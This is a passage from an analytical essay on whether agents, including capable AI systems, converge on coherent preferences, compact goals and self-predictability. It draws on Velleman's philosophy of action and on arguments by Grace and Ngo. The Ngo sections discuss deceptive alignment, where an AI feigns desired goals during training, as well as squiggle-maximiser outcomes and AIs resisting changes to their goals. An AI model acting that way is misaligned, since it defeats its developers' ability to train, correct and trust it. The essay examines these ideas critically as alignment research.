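Seror trained the model on 90% of the problems, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The model predicted the share of people who chose the left-hand lottery. Its mean squared error was 0.0117, a typical error of about 11 percentage points. A neural network that had to follow expected utility theory scored 0.0222, or about 15 points. Only one network, which was more flexible, did better than the model, at 0.0114, and it did much worse than the model when Seror applied both to a separate set of lottery problems.

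About half of the weight went to the "always left" and "always right" rules, which Seror interprets as inattention among online participants. When Seror removed these two rules, the error rose to 0.0201, most of the way back to the level of the expected utility network. This makes it harder to claim that people were following the other ten rules. A mixture of the two can produce any share of left-hand choices, so it can stand in for several kinds of noise as well as inattention. However, the mixture can't fit arbitrary shares across problems. When Seror shuffled the target shares among the problems, the model did no better than predicting the same share every time.

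The twelve rules are short, and the model doesn't require the resulting choices to be transitive, so it can forecast a group's choices even when they contain cycles. But someone who could predict that 60% of people will take the left-hand lottery might still be unsure which lottery they would take themselves.

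## Would an agent that aims to understand itself want all three?

Limits on memory and computing time can push an agent towards one of the three properties, and a desire to understand itself might do the same. Consistent preferences, a short goal and predictable behaviour all sound helpful for self-understanding, so an agent with this desire may seem to have a reason to want all three. In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) makes the drive towards self-understanding part of every action. He also treats an intention as a self-fulfilling belief.

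His example is a fit of crying. At first you cry uncontrollably, which is mere behaviour. Then you regain control, see what you are crying about and settle down to have a good cry, which is an action. Grief causes the tears throughout, but in the second stage you also see that crying makes sense given your grief, and this helps keep you crying. If you couldn't think of anything to cry about, you would wonder why you were crying and the tears would taper off.

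Making sense to the agent is thus a *constitutive aim* of action, one that something must have to count as an action. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, compares it to the aim of soccer. People kicking a ball around a field aren't playing soccer unless they are trying to score more goals than their opponents. Belief also has a constitutive aim, which is truth. People form beliefs on topics that matter to them and act on motives they already have, and the constitutive aim restricts which beliefs they accept and which actions they take. Nobody tries to collect as many truths or do as many understandable things as possible.

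On this view, a reason for doing something is a consideration that would help the agent explain doing it. In an example from Velleman's *Self to Self* (2020), an interest in jazz is a reason to go to nightclubs because it makes going there understandable. A reason against doing something makes it harder to explain. For example, a shopper with plenty of shoes may stop and think "What am I doing?", and "buying shoes I don't need" doesn't answer the question.

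In a review of *How We Get Along*, Hazlett (2009) objects that a hungry person who bites into a bagel does something understandable without trying to. Velleman can accept that the person isn't consciously trying, because he thinks the drive to understand oneself works mostly unconsciously. The drive is also never the main motive. Here it only supports or opposes what hunger already inclines the person to do.

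### Foreseeing an act and explaining it

An agent that aims to understand itself wants a description of what it is doing that also explains why it is doing it. According to Velleman, it gets this knowledge by not doing anything until it knows that it is going to do it. So it needs self-predictability more directly than the other two properties, but it has to predict its actions only a moment ahead. The hash seeker can't say today which number it will submit tomorrow. When it submits one, it knows that it is about to do so and why, because it has just checked that the number's hash begins with 32 zeros. It can therefore fully explain its action despite its 33 bits of surprise about the exact number.

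An agent can also predict its own act accurately without being able to explain it. Boswell discusses a character called Freudian Dave, who kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives and cannot say why when asked. If Dave knelt every evening at six, he could soon predict it with near certainty and still find it baffling.

Schapiro (2014), in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, describes two ways an hour set aside for grading papers might go. In one, the grader browses the web, answers emails and shops, and might well say afterwards, "I don't know what I've been doing!" People often predict this kind of weakness in themselves, so the hour can have low surprise in bits and still be hard to understand. In the other, the grader expects to be distracted but works efficiently, which is easy to understand despite the high surprise.

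Schapiro suggests that the first grader lacks a clear view of their own motives, but doubts that this is what Velleman means by failing to make sense. Velleman replies that it is. People get used to describing themselves in ways that aren't quite true yet and relying on their later actions to make the descriptions true. For example, thinking "I'll grade these papers" usually leads someone to grade them. Weakness of will occurs when someone relies on this habit but their other motives are too strong for the thought to come true.

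### Short explanations and short goals

A short description of an agent's goal helps the agent understand itself only if it helps explain what the agent does. The scrambler's rule fits in 300 characters and determines all its choices, but "my rule picked the lamp" doesn't connect the lamp to anything else the scrambler wants or believes. The length of a goal is also distinct from the length of the explanations based on it.

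People usually explain themselves piecemeal. In Velleman's examples, someone whistles because they are happy, refuses wine because they don't drink, and worries about a man's problems because the two are friends. He argues that philosophers distort such explanations when they try to recast every one as a means to some end. Suppose a person has 50 such traits and attachments. Listing them takes 50 sentences, but explaining any one act may take only one. A person whose single goal is to maximise the total happiness in the world has a much shorter list. But to explain why they bought one coat and not another, they may have to compare the effects of both purchases on thousands of people. The person with the longer list would find it easier to understand most of what they do.

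An agent that aims to understand itself still has some reason to prefer short explanations, because if two explanations cover the same acts equally well, the shorter one is easier to remember and apply. Velleman points out that when people consciously adopt a norm, they gain a general description of part of their conduct, and with it a new incentive to keep that description true. Someone who has refused wine twelve times for twelve different reasons might decide that they don't drink. They then have one explanation instead of twelve, and they will refuse a thirteenth glass that they might otherwise have accepted.

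### When conflict makes an agent hard to understand

Velleman connects the aim of self-understanding to coherence through the axioms of decision theory. He argues that the axioms are norms of rationality because an agent whose preferences satisfy them can always describe those preferences in a unified way, and such a description gives it self-knowledge.

A ranking has a far shorter description than the table reader's coin tosses, so an agent that wanted to understand itself would have good reason to prefer the ranking. But the argument doesn't show that the ranking explains much. If the order is random, the ranker can say that the kettle is in 87th place and the lamp in 412th, but not why it prefers the kettle. The argument also doesn't show that incoherent preferences lack a unified description, and in fact some have a very short one.

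The flat-hunter who goes by the best two out of three on price, size and location is an example. Suppose she is comparing these flats:

| Flat | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Someone choosing between three flats might prefer A to B for its price and size, B to C for its price and location, and C to A for its size and location. Her preferences form a cycle, but she can predict each choice and explain it in a sentence, so she understands herself about as well as anyone choosing a flat could.

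Now suppose she lives in A, and a letting agent offers her C for a fee, then B for another fee, then A for a third. She wants to save money, so when she considers the third move, she may well find that paying three fees to live where she started makes as little sense as buying shoes she doesn't need. On Velleman's theory, this gives her a reason to refuse. But refusing that one move is enough, and she doesn't have to turn her preferences into a ranking. If nobody offers her such a series of moves, the cycle never produces anything she finds hard to explain.

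Velleman's discussion of psychology in *Self to Self* supports this limited role for coherence. He takes up the psychologist Prescott Lecky's idea that people want consistency because predictable and intelligible things are consistent, and not for its own sake. Lecky's example is a bright pupil who keeps misspelling words despite extra tutoring, because spelling well would clash with his picture of himself as a poor speller. Velleman thinks Lecky overstates the effect, but if it exists at all, it is a tendency to match a self-image. The pupil can match his self-image while also wanting good marks, which would leave him conflicted about every spelling test.

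According to Hazlett, Velleman doesn't think inconsistency and ambivalence are always faults. Part of the explanation, which Schapiro gives, is that Velleman thinks other animals also face conflicting motives, so overcoming conflict can't be the task that distinguishes rational agents. He thinks the failure peculiar to rational agents is self-deception. Someone who knows they are torn between two careers has a preferential gap but isn't deceived about anything.

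### Understanding a life as a story

An agent can also understand its life as a story. Velleman (2015) argues in *Meaning* that storytelling and causal explanation give different kinds of understanding. A story needs actions that make psychological sense, but such actions don't always form a story. Ward (2019) explains the difference in *Moving Stories* by saying that a story gives understanding through a sequence of feelings. The beginning arouses an emotion, the middle complicates it and the end resolves it, leaving the audience with a settled feeling about everything that happened.

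A woman might train as a cellist, injure her hand and learn to repair violins. She then spends six years looking after her father before starting an orchestra for people who gave up their instruments when they were young. She cares about music, craft, her father and her neighbours, and none of these is just a means to another. A full statement of her preferences would have to specify how much of each she would give up for the others in a great many situations. Yet she understands her life well. Because of the orchestra, she can see her injury and her years of repairing other people's instruments as part of a life she is glad of.

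Someone may come to understand her life as a story only at the end, having been able to predict almost none of it at twenty. Such an understanding can also include conflict because, as Ward points out, good stories can contain gaps and inconsistencies. Wanting a good story can even be a reason to do what economists regard as a mistake. A doctoral student may carry on with a failing thesis because giving up would leave the years already spent on it without any emotional resolution. An adviser who considered only the future benefits and drawbacks might tell the student to stop. The student's preferences could still be coherent if "finishing what I started" is part of the outcome, but the wish for a good ending explains the choice whether or not those preferences are coherent.

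The philosopher Galen Strawson reports having no sense of life as a narrative. Ward thinks the pull of an emotional ending could still guide the choices of someone who never notices it. Either way, an agent needn't fit everything into a single plot. Velleman holds that people tell themselves many small, disconnected stories, about eating a meal, answering the phone or scratching an itch, and never combine most of them. An agent whose life consists of such episodes might understand each one but have no short account of the whole.

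### The lazy agent

*How We Get Along* (Velleman, 2009) discusses a lazy person who also has ambitions. Suppose she wants to write a novel but has spent the afternoon on the sofa. Her laziness explains the afternoon well. If reasons are considerations that make an act understandable, it seems to follow that her laziness is a reason to stay on the sofa. That is hard to accept. Even philosophers who think all reasons depend on a person's own desires would usually say she is acting irrationally, because her laziness is keeping her from something she wants more.

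Velleman answers that the lazy agent is in conflict, and that her life would be simpler, and so easier to understand, without the laziness. One critic replies that this gives her a reason to become a different person but doesn't change what she has most reason to do this afternoon. Reform takes effort, and given her character, making an effort may be what makes least sense for her to do. Velleman calls such a position a "rational dead end", because she can see that a different life would be simpler but has no intelligible first step towards it.

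She could also simplify her life by giving up the novel. Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, points out that Velleman's answer assumes she either can't do this or would make less sense if she did than if she overcame her laziness. Rees doubts that this always holds, and the doubt seems justified. A contented idler is at least as easy to describe as a disciplined novelist, about as easy to predict, and much easier to become. A wish to be simple and predictable therefore doesn't help her choose between the two.

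She might come to understand herself better without changing her preferences. Each Sunday she may prefer to write on Monday, and each Monday prefer to stay on the sofa. Her preferences then reverse like those of the present-biased chooser. If she admits that she always puts things off, she can predict the reversal and explain it.

### Making more sense by becoming worse

Rees also argues that some people with vices would make no more sense, to themselves or to others, if they reformed, and that someone may make more sense by becoming more vicious. Suppose a landlord cheats nearly all of his tenants but occasionally, for no reason he can identify, lets one off a month's rent. His generosity puzzles him and everyone who knows him. If he stopped being generous, he would be a worse man, but he would be simpler, easier to predict and less conflicted.

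In *Self to Self*, Velleman accepts part of this. He thinks practical reason requires people to develop interests that won't give them reason to act immorally. People who don't may have such reasons. Ideals can still help them act well, but they would be somewhat irrational in doing so. So Velleman could agree that the landlord now has reason to cheat, but say that the landlord went wrong earlier by becoming the sort of person he is.

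In his other reply, Velleman argues that people understand themselves more easily when they share a way of life and can make themselves understood to others. He argues that this favours honest cooperation and makes practical reason "pro-moral", meaning that it pushes ways of life towards morality without guaranteeing that each person always has reason to act morally.

This reply depends on what happens over long periods and does little for the landlord's present tenants. Shared ways of life can also be cruel. Hazlett gives the example of a committed racist who can find no intelligible way to drink from the same fountain as people of the race they despise. Neighbours in a community that shares this attitude would understand the refusal. The pressure towards self-understanding seems mainly to favour regular behaviour, which can be good or bad.

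Rees also objects that people sometimes deliberately act in ways that fit neither their own picture of themselves nor anyone else's. Velleman could answer that boredom with caution may explain why a cautious accountant takes up skydiving. But if any whim counts as an explanation, the aim of understanding oneself rules out very little, and would give an agent even less reason to seek simple goals or consistent preferences.

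### Must every agent have this aim?

Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, grants for the sake of argument that every action aims at making sense, but denies that all agents must therefore share a motive. He compares actions to searches. Anyone searching for their keys wants to find their keys, and anyone searching for a dog wants to find the dog, but it doesn't follow that all searchers want to find the same thing or have a general desire to find things. Similarly, a cook may be trying to make shrimp Alfredo in a way that makes sense, while sighing over the pan without trying to make sense of the sighing. Someone who has never heard of the dish has no such aim, but can still be an agent by trying to make sense of other things.

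Velleman replies that the cook had to choose between shrimp Alfredo and something else. The cook aimed to make whichever made more sense, and an aim that concerned only shrimp Alfredo couldn't have guided that choice. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the aim covers all the options in one choice. An agent could want today's choice to make sense, and tomorrow's too, without wanting the two to make sense together. The flat-hunter may be like this when she compares two flats at a time. An aim that narrow would give an agent hardly any reason to want a ranking or a single short goal.

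Clark suggests that Velleman could fall back on the claim that human beings can't help wanting to understand themselves. Velleman reviews much of the psychological research that bears on this claim. In a classic experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, people did a very tedious task and then agreed to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $20 to say so still thought the task was tedious, while those paid only $1 came to believe it had been enjoyable. Velleman's explanation is that $20 seemed to account for the lie and $1 didn't, so the second group made sense of what they had said by deciding that they had meant it.

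Another explanation is that they didn't want to look foolish. Velleman therefore gives more weight to experiments on emotions that few people find flattering. Dolf Zillman and colleagues had someone anger their subjects, who then exercised hard. Subjects who had to wait before they could retaliate did so more fiercely than those who could retaliate soon after exercising. According to the researchers, those who waited no longer put their arousal down to the exercise, so they took it for anger and behaved accordingly.

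Velleman calls his conclusions tentative, but the experiments make it plausible that people tend to act in line with how they understand themselves. They provide little evidence about agents that aren't human. They also suggest that a false explanation can satisfy the drive to understand oneself. The people who received $1 had a tidier account of their behaviour afterwards, and on Velleman's reading they got it by deceiving themselves about what they had believed at the time.

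Clark reports that David Enoch questions whether an agent has any reason to care about the aim. Enoch asks why anyone should perform actions rather than "shmactions", which are just like actions except that they lack the constitutive aim. Velleman answers that anyone who asks this is already thinking about what to do, and so is trying to make sense of their behaviour. He adds that the aim supports itself, because people who notice that they tend to do what makes sense can make better sense of this tendency by adopting it as a norm.

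One critic argues that the aim of self-understanding can also undermine itself. A committed utilitarian believes that only happiness matters. Given this belief, it makes most sense for her to treat self-understanding as a basis for deciding what to do only where it makes someone happier. If she deliberates as Velleman describes, she will conclude that the aim guiding her deliberation has no authority of its own.

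The objection counts strongly against the claim that every agent will endorse the aim of understanding itself, but it doesn't show that the aim stops influencing the utilitarian. Velleman allows that considerations can move an agent as reasons even when the agent doesn't think of them as reasons. So the utilitarian might keep acting in ways she can explain, while seeing no value in being coherent, simple or self-predictable unless it makes people happier.

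## Do capable agents converge on compact utility functions?

A committed utilitarian cares about one thing and can state it in a sentence. Some writers on AI expect any sufficiently capable agent to end up with a goal of roughly that form, though perhaps one that nobody else would value. The full argument has five steps:

1. Capable agents avoid sure losses.
2. An agent that avoids sure losses has coherent preferences.
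3. An agent with coherent preferences has a utility function.
4. A capable agent's utility function is compact.
5. An agent with a compact utility function behaves in ways that are easy to foresee.

Each step needs a premise that people often leave out.

| Step | Property involved | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | The agent meets offers that could cost it something, and can learn to avoid the loss |
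| 2 | Coherence | An agent can avoid losses only by satisfying all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms |
| 3 | Coherence | Outcomes are narrower than whole histories, since otherwise every agent passes |
| 4 | Simplicity | Some pressure makes goals shorter as well as consistent |
| 5 | Predictability | The best action is quick to work out |

Step 2 is false as it stands, because the pizza agent has a preferential gap and can still avoid sure losses by remembering what it turned down. The step also treats a standard of rationality as a prediction. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue about which preferences are rational, whereas Thornley asks whether sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy the axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that no theorem settles that question.

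Step 3 is a theorem if "coherent" is meant in its strict sense. Step 5 fails for the hash seeker, which has a one-line goal but can't predict its own choice in time.

Step 4 introduces simplicity, and it can look harmless because "compact" can mean short relative to something else. One commenter on AI safety observes that people invented utility functions as a compact way to describe preferences, so "my utility function is X" should be much shorter than a full list of the preferences. That is true of any coherent agent, even one with a random ranking of 1,000 items. But people want to conclude that the goal is short in absolute terms, like "as many paperclips as possible", and the random ranking takes 8,530 bits to describe, which is far too many to count as short in that sense.

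### Simplicity as the missing premise

In an online discussion of whether utility functions are a good way to think about agents, one participant noted that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, and no longer knew what people who defended coherence arguments were defending. Another suggested adding the assumption that agents are more likely to have simple goals and simple beliefs than complicated ones. This restores some content to the arguments, because it leads to different predictions from the assumption that agents have simple policies.

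Suppose someone has walked to work down Mill Street every day for a year. Their behaviour fits both a short policy, "walks down Mill Street", and a short goal combined with a world-model, "wants to get to work, and knows the town". If workmen close the street, the policy gives no guidance, while the goal and world-model predict a detour. The second commenter thought that simple goals and beliefs would usually predict people's behaviour better than simple policies in unusual situations where people have time to think.

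The same commenter then stated the claim that capable agents' behaviour will tend to be explainable by a simple utility function, and not merely by a simple policy. They said the usual coherence arguments were certainly not the argument for this, and were unsure whether simplicity could be built into them. They were more confident that the simplicity assumption "embodies the content of the debate". This seems right, and it is a considerable concession from someone defending utility theory.

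The first commenter accepted that goals and beliefs predict people well, but took this as support for everyday talk about goals, not for the mathematics. Utility theory makes some common goals look very complicated. The rule "never lie" is two words long, but its utility function can't just be "the fewer lies I tell, the better", because an agent with that goal would tell one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow, which the rule forbids. A person who lives by a few such rules may have a simple policy and a rather long utility function. Assuming that capable agents have short utility functions therefore means assuming that they don't live by such rules.

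### What pressure towards coherence selects

Step 4 would follow if the pressures that make agents coherent also made their goals short. Grace describes three ways these pressures could act. An agent may have reasons to reform its own preferences. Designers, or a selection process that rewards success, may favour coherent agents. And coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace's main example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for its user. It buys one for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes, when the $5 membership would have let them use the gym in the mornings too. The program's goals for its user include having a membership, having a better one and saving money, but it weighs these differently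 in each comparison.

Assigning the morning classes a single dollar value would remove the waste. At $1.50 a week, the program would refuse the upgrade. At $2.50, it would accept the upgrade and refuse the discount. Either value would make its choices consistent without removing any of its goals.

Grace expects most reforms to be like this. The reformed agent resembles the original but has less internal conflict. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting a particular sequence of trades, or to want to ride a dolphin, though either goal could be coherent.

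If reform works this way, the agent ends up with a nearby consistent utility function, whatever its length. Suppose an agent cares about 1,000 goods, and its exchange rates between them are all slightly vague. If it makes every rate exact, it has 999 numbers to store. "Count blue balls and ignore everything else" would also be coherent, and far shorter, but adopting it would mean giving up 999 things the agent wants. Once the agent has stopped wasting money, coherence gives it no further reason to shorten the list. Sometimes every repair produces an equally long result. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal leaves a ranking of three items.

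Another of Grace's examples shows how a goal can be coherent without being simple. An agent might value red balls at ten blue balls, except for "Tuesday-red" balls, which it values at fifteen. This takes longer to state than a single exchange rate, but the agent faces no obvious internal pressure to change because its values are coherent. Pressure might come from its owner. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. The owner then has reason to remove the exception, which would shorten the AI's goal. But this happens only because the owner's valuation is simpler, and an owner with complicated tastes would want the AI's to be complicated too.

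Competition is the most likely of the three to favour particular goals, since agents that accumulate resources may displace agents that don't. Grace says only that competition probably pushes agents to consistently value the resources they need to survive. Agents could do this while wanting those resources for very different and very complicated purposes.

Grace also argues that coherent agents affect the world more forcefully. For example, two people who want to go to different places and keep changing drivers will cover less distance in any direction than either would alone. This is a good reason to expect coherent agents to be more effective, but Grace leaves open how strong the pressure toward coherence is. After hundreds of thousands of years in which that pressure could have acted, many people still violate independence in the Allais paradox, a pair of lottery problems. Grace adds that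 this is weak evidence about machines, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took human evolution that long.

### Ngo's argument from compression

The most explicit attempt to supply the missing premise is one that Richard Ngo published in 2024. Ngo presents it as a reconstruction of ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and doesn't claim to endorse it or that Yudkowsky would. It aims to show that a superintelligent AI might plausibly become a "squiggle maximiser", which fills the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to humans, such as molecules of a particular shape. Ngo gives three premises:

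1. As agents become more intelligent, strong forces compress their representations.
2. The simplest goals are highly decomposable and broad in scope.
3. Increasingly intelligent AIs will converge on goals of this kind.

The first premise assumes that intelligence means finding and using patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can store "a cat" and whatever details the pattern leaves out, instead of every pixel. Ngo makes no claim about how this happens. Scientists make discoveries by debating, writing and sometimes in dreams, but in each case they succeed by finding a compressed account of their data.

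In the second premise, a goal is decomposable if an agent can evaluate it by adding up separate parts, without considering how the parts interact. A goal has broad scope if it has no tight limits on where it applies. Ngo compares making squiggles "in this room" with making them anywhere in the region that light from here could ever reach. The second region is larger, but physics defines it more cleanly. A precise definition of a room would have to deal with doorways, corridors and tents, and with human customs about what counts as a room.

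Ngo first used the even simpler goal of making as many squiggles as possible, with no limit. Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rationality, so Ngo concluded that such functions may have hidden complexity. Ngo calls all these comparisons of simplicity vague and speculative.

The second premise treats short description, broad scope and decomposability as if they went together, but a goal can have some of these properties without the others. A sum of 1,000 arbitrary tables is decomposable, but its description is very long. "At least one squiggle exists somewhere" is about as short as "as many squiggles as possible" and just as broad in scope, but it isn't decomposable, because a second squiggle adds nothing if there is already a first. An agent with that goal might guard its squiggle carefully, but it would have no reason to turn the universe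 into squiggles. Camara's theorem gives a better reason to expect decomposable goals, since they are often easier to act on, but that reason doesn't depend on how long their descriptions are.

Yudkowsky gives a separate explanation for why the squiggles are small. If each one scores a point and material is limited, an agent scores most by making each squiggle as small as it can be and still count. He compares this to buying cookies that cost a dollar instead of ones that cost a hundred thousand dollars. He treats small squiggles as an obvious guess and says that nothing important depends on it.

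For the third premise, Ngo has to explain why training wouldn't prevent such a goal. The explanation relies on deceptive alignment, in which an AI has goals other than those its developers want but behaves as they want so that they will trust it. Such an AI behaves in much the same way during training whatever its final goal is, so training might simplify the goal without visibly changing the AI's behaviour.

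But Ngo had earlier described a process that could work the other way. If a hidden goal hardly affects what the AI does, it might be simpler for the AI to lose that goal and be motivated directly by the human values it already acts on. So simplicity alone doesn't determine which of these happens.

### Turning many values into one

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo describes how an agent's goals might become simpler. In value systematisation, an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

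Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, such as that honesty, kindness and dignity matter. They come to care mainly about maximising welfare, and treat the other values as approximations to it or ways of achieving it. Versions of utilitarianism differ in how much they simplify the original values. One defines welfare as a list of objectively good things, and so keeps many of those values. A second counts the satisfaction of preferences, which is simpler but includes preferences that seem pointless. A third counts only pleasure. An extreme supporter of the third would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Ngo points out that if small brain circuits turn out to produce happiness, this would be a kind of squiggle maximisation.

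Ngo treats systematising values as a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, which means preserving one's existing values. Utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who value simplicity much more than conservatism. Others systematise less, for example by combining several separate worries about nature into one commitment to environmentalism. People rarely want to systematise their tastes in food, and Ngo thinks AIs may systematise their values much less than humans do.

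It isn't obvious why an agent would simplify its values. One commenter on the essay asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about some simpler value W that generates them. The agent could instead use W for quick calculations and occasionally check that W still served X, Y and Z.

Ngo replied that X, Y and Z are often too vague to check against. Before Darwin, people noticed that animals seemed well fitted to their surroundings, but their concept of fitness was confused. The theory of evolution both explained and changed that concept. Similarly, someone with two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict. The commenter answered that such people hesitate but eventually act, so they must be weighing the rules somehow. Ngo rejected this as a description of people who live by moral rules. They may say that it is right to pull a lever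 that diverts a runaway trolley and wrong to push someone in front of it, but also that using a lever makes no moral difference.

Ngo is right that many values don't cover every case and that an agent may want to fill the gaps, but it can do so without adopting a simpler value. Another commenter compared moral judgement to chess, where experts' rules become finer and gain more exceptions as the players improve. A third person objected that chess has one correct unifying value, winning the game. That is true, but a chess player can learn from losing that a rule was bad. An agent has no comparable way to learn that W is a better value than the longer list it replaced.

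The process can also drop values that don't fit. Suppose an agent has ten values of equal length and replaces nine of them with a single new value of the same length. The tenth now takes up half of the description, so dropping it would halve the description's length. Ngo mentions this possibility as *value concretisation*, where values become narrower and more specific. For instance, an AI that values resources in general might come to value only money if money is the only resource it encounters in training. Both changes shorten the description of the agent's goals without removing any incoherence.

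Systematisation also makes step 5 harder to defend. In another of Ngo's examples, someone values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Their goal may now be shorter, but they can no longer easily forecast whether they will tell the truth tomorrow, because they have to work out whether a lie would do more good.

### Speed, and the difference between goals and beliefs

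Later in 2024, Ngo raised several objections to the argument from compression. One is that very compressed knowledge is slow to use. In principle, chemistry follows from the Standard Model of particle physics, but working out how to bake bread that way would take too long to be useful. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution could forget many facts about animals and derive them again later, but it is more useful to keep them, so the ranger ends up storing more than before.

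Ngo therefore replaced compression with *systematicity*, which is roughly the extent to which an agent's representations form a hierarchy, so that it could derive the lower ones from a few simple ones at the top. Ngo compares a simple mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few competing power blocs. The revised premise is more plausible than the original, but it concerns only the top of the hierarchy and gives up the claim that intelligence makes the whole mind shorter to describe.

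*Value systematization* argues that speed is less of a problem for goals. A utilitarian can work out once that keeping promises usually does good, then rely on that result thousands of times instead of calculating everyone's welfare before each decision. Someone with many unranked values may take longer to decide, as when religious scholars debate how an old rule applies to modern life.

A second objection is that intelligence may compress goals much less than beliefs, because only beliefs have to match the world. A mind could have an excellent theory of physics and still want something complicated. Ngo replies that the line between goals and beliefs is unclear, since wanting a key in order to open a door is much like believing that the key would be good for opening it. Even a final goal, Ngo suggests, is roughly a belief that achieving something would be good. Ngo also argues that agents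 benefit from systematising their goals for some of the same reasons they benefit from systematising their beliefs. An agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently, and one that pursues its goals hard will keep finding odd cases that its old categories don't cover.

The first reply works for means but not for ends. If the key doesn't fit, the agent learns that its belief about the key was wrong. If it wants 1,000 different things for their own sake, no observation will reveal that it should have wanted one. The second reply does give a reason to settle conflicts, but Ngo's own example shows that settling them can either preserve a simple theory or make it more complex. Some moral philosophers settle a hard case by accepting an unwelcome conclusion and keeping their theory simple, while others settle it by adding a complication, which makes their theory longer.

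### Agents that protect their goals

Ngo finds a third objection more compelling. An agent usually doesn't want its final goals to change much, because its future self would then stop pursuing what it wants now. So if it has a choice, it may accept some loss of intelligence to keep its present goals. Becoming more intelligent wouldn't weaken its reason to keep them.

*Value systematization* makes a similar case against squiggles. An AI would start with goals related to its training tasks, and maximising squiggles would be alien and undesirable from the perspective of those goals. Artificial networks are less tightly limited than human brains in their size and in how much data they can learn from, so they may need simplicity less. Even a superintelligence would have concepts at many levels, from molecules up to societies. Expressed in those concepts, "maximise power" or "maximise intelligence"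 might be about as short as a description of a squiggle and much closer to the AI's original goals. Ngo thinks "maximise human flourishing" might compare almost as well.

The objection applies only where the agent can influence the change. Training can alter a network's goals without the network choosing or noticing it, and small changes might add up to one that the original agent would have resisted. In that case, the result depends on what training favours rather than on intelligent agents seeking simplicity.

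### Cleverer animals and longer goals

One critic of Ngo's argument argues that goals seem to become more complicated as intelligence increases, from paramecium to dog to person. The critic also cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. Tao may represent calculus more compactly than other people do, but he also represents much mathematics that they don't represent at all. Better concepts can shorten each of an agent's old goals, as the concept of evenness did for the AI choosing numbers, while giving the agent many new goals.

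Some of those new goals will be very short, but longer goals multiply faster. If an agent's vocabulary grows from 1,000 concepts to a million, the number of possible three-concept sequences rises from 10⁹ to 10¹⁸, and the number of ten-concept sequences from 10³⁰ to 10⁶⁰. As with the tables of random preferences, counting possible goals doesn't show which ones agents will acquire. The existence of some new short goals doesn't show this either, so it isn't enough to support Ngo's argument. Ngo also finds it somewhat worrying that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure, seems to correlate with intelligence. But that trend is within one species, among people who have studied moral philosophy, and most of them keep the friendships and tastes they had before.

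Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence's goals could be complicated. Asked whether they might be as complicated as a typical human's preferences about how to structure civilisation, he said he wouldn't be shocked if they were "far more complicated than human ones". He thinks this would most likely happen if training produced internal preferences much faster than evolution and animal learning did, and many of those preferences survived the AI's reflection on them. He considers the second condition much less likely than the first. Alternatively, detailed noise might enter the first version of the process the AI uses to reflect on its goals, and then remain fixed.

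When someone asked for odds, Yudkowsky put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles at about one in four. He had never considered the question, and said the figure might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. Even if the figure is right, such a superintelligence would more likely mainly value something else.

### Simplicity from training

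Training might also supply the premise missing from step 4. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce its errors. Many researchers think this favours simple functions, because more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Simplicity could also improve performance, since a network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others.

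Both reasons apply to everything the network computes, and its goal may be a tiny part of that. A network with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes 8 × 10¹¹ bits to store. A utility function that gives a separate 20-bit value to each of 1,000 outcomes takes 20,000 bits, one part in 40 million. Replacing it with a one-line goal would save almost nothing overall, and would increase the total if the network then needed a larger world-model to work out what to do. Ngo also notes that an agent with simple values may need more complex strategies.

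Simplicity would matter more under one of Ngo's suggestions, which is that developers might reward AIs for accurately describing what they intend to do before they do it. The AIs might then learn to prefer intentions that they can describe and justify quickly. This training would connect short descriptions with self-predictability, because an accurate description of an intention is also a forecast of the AI's behavior. But it would shorten the plan for each task, and an AI could have a short plan for every task without having a short goal that covers them all.

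Existing models provide more evidence about whether capable agents are coherent than about whether their utility functions are compact. Utility Engineering found that larger models' choices fit a utility function better, but the fitted function had separate numbers for each of 500 outcomes. Choices can fit such a function well even if it has no shorter description.

### Becoming a maximiser and building one

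*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), an essay by DragonGod, argues that capable agents won't have a single fixed utility function of any length. It defines strong coherence as having final goals that never change, so that the agent's decisions approximately maximise the expected value of one utility function over states of the world. DragonGod thinks that neither humans nor other animals are strongly coherent. Evolution selected fear, play and friendship because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but animals came to value them for their own sake. On this view, values are context-dependent influences on decisions, and deep learning will probably produce values of the same kind.

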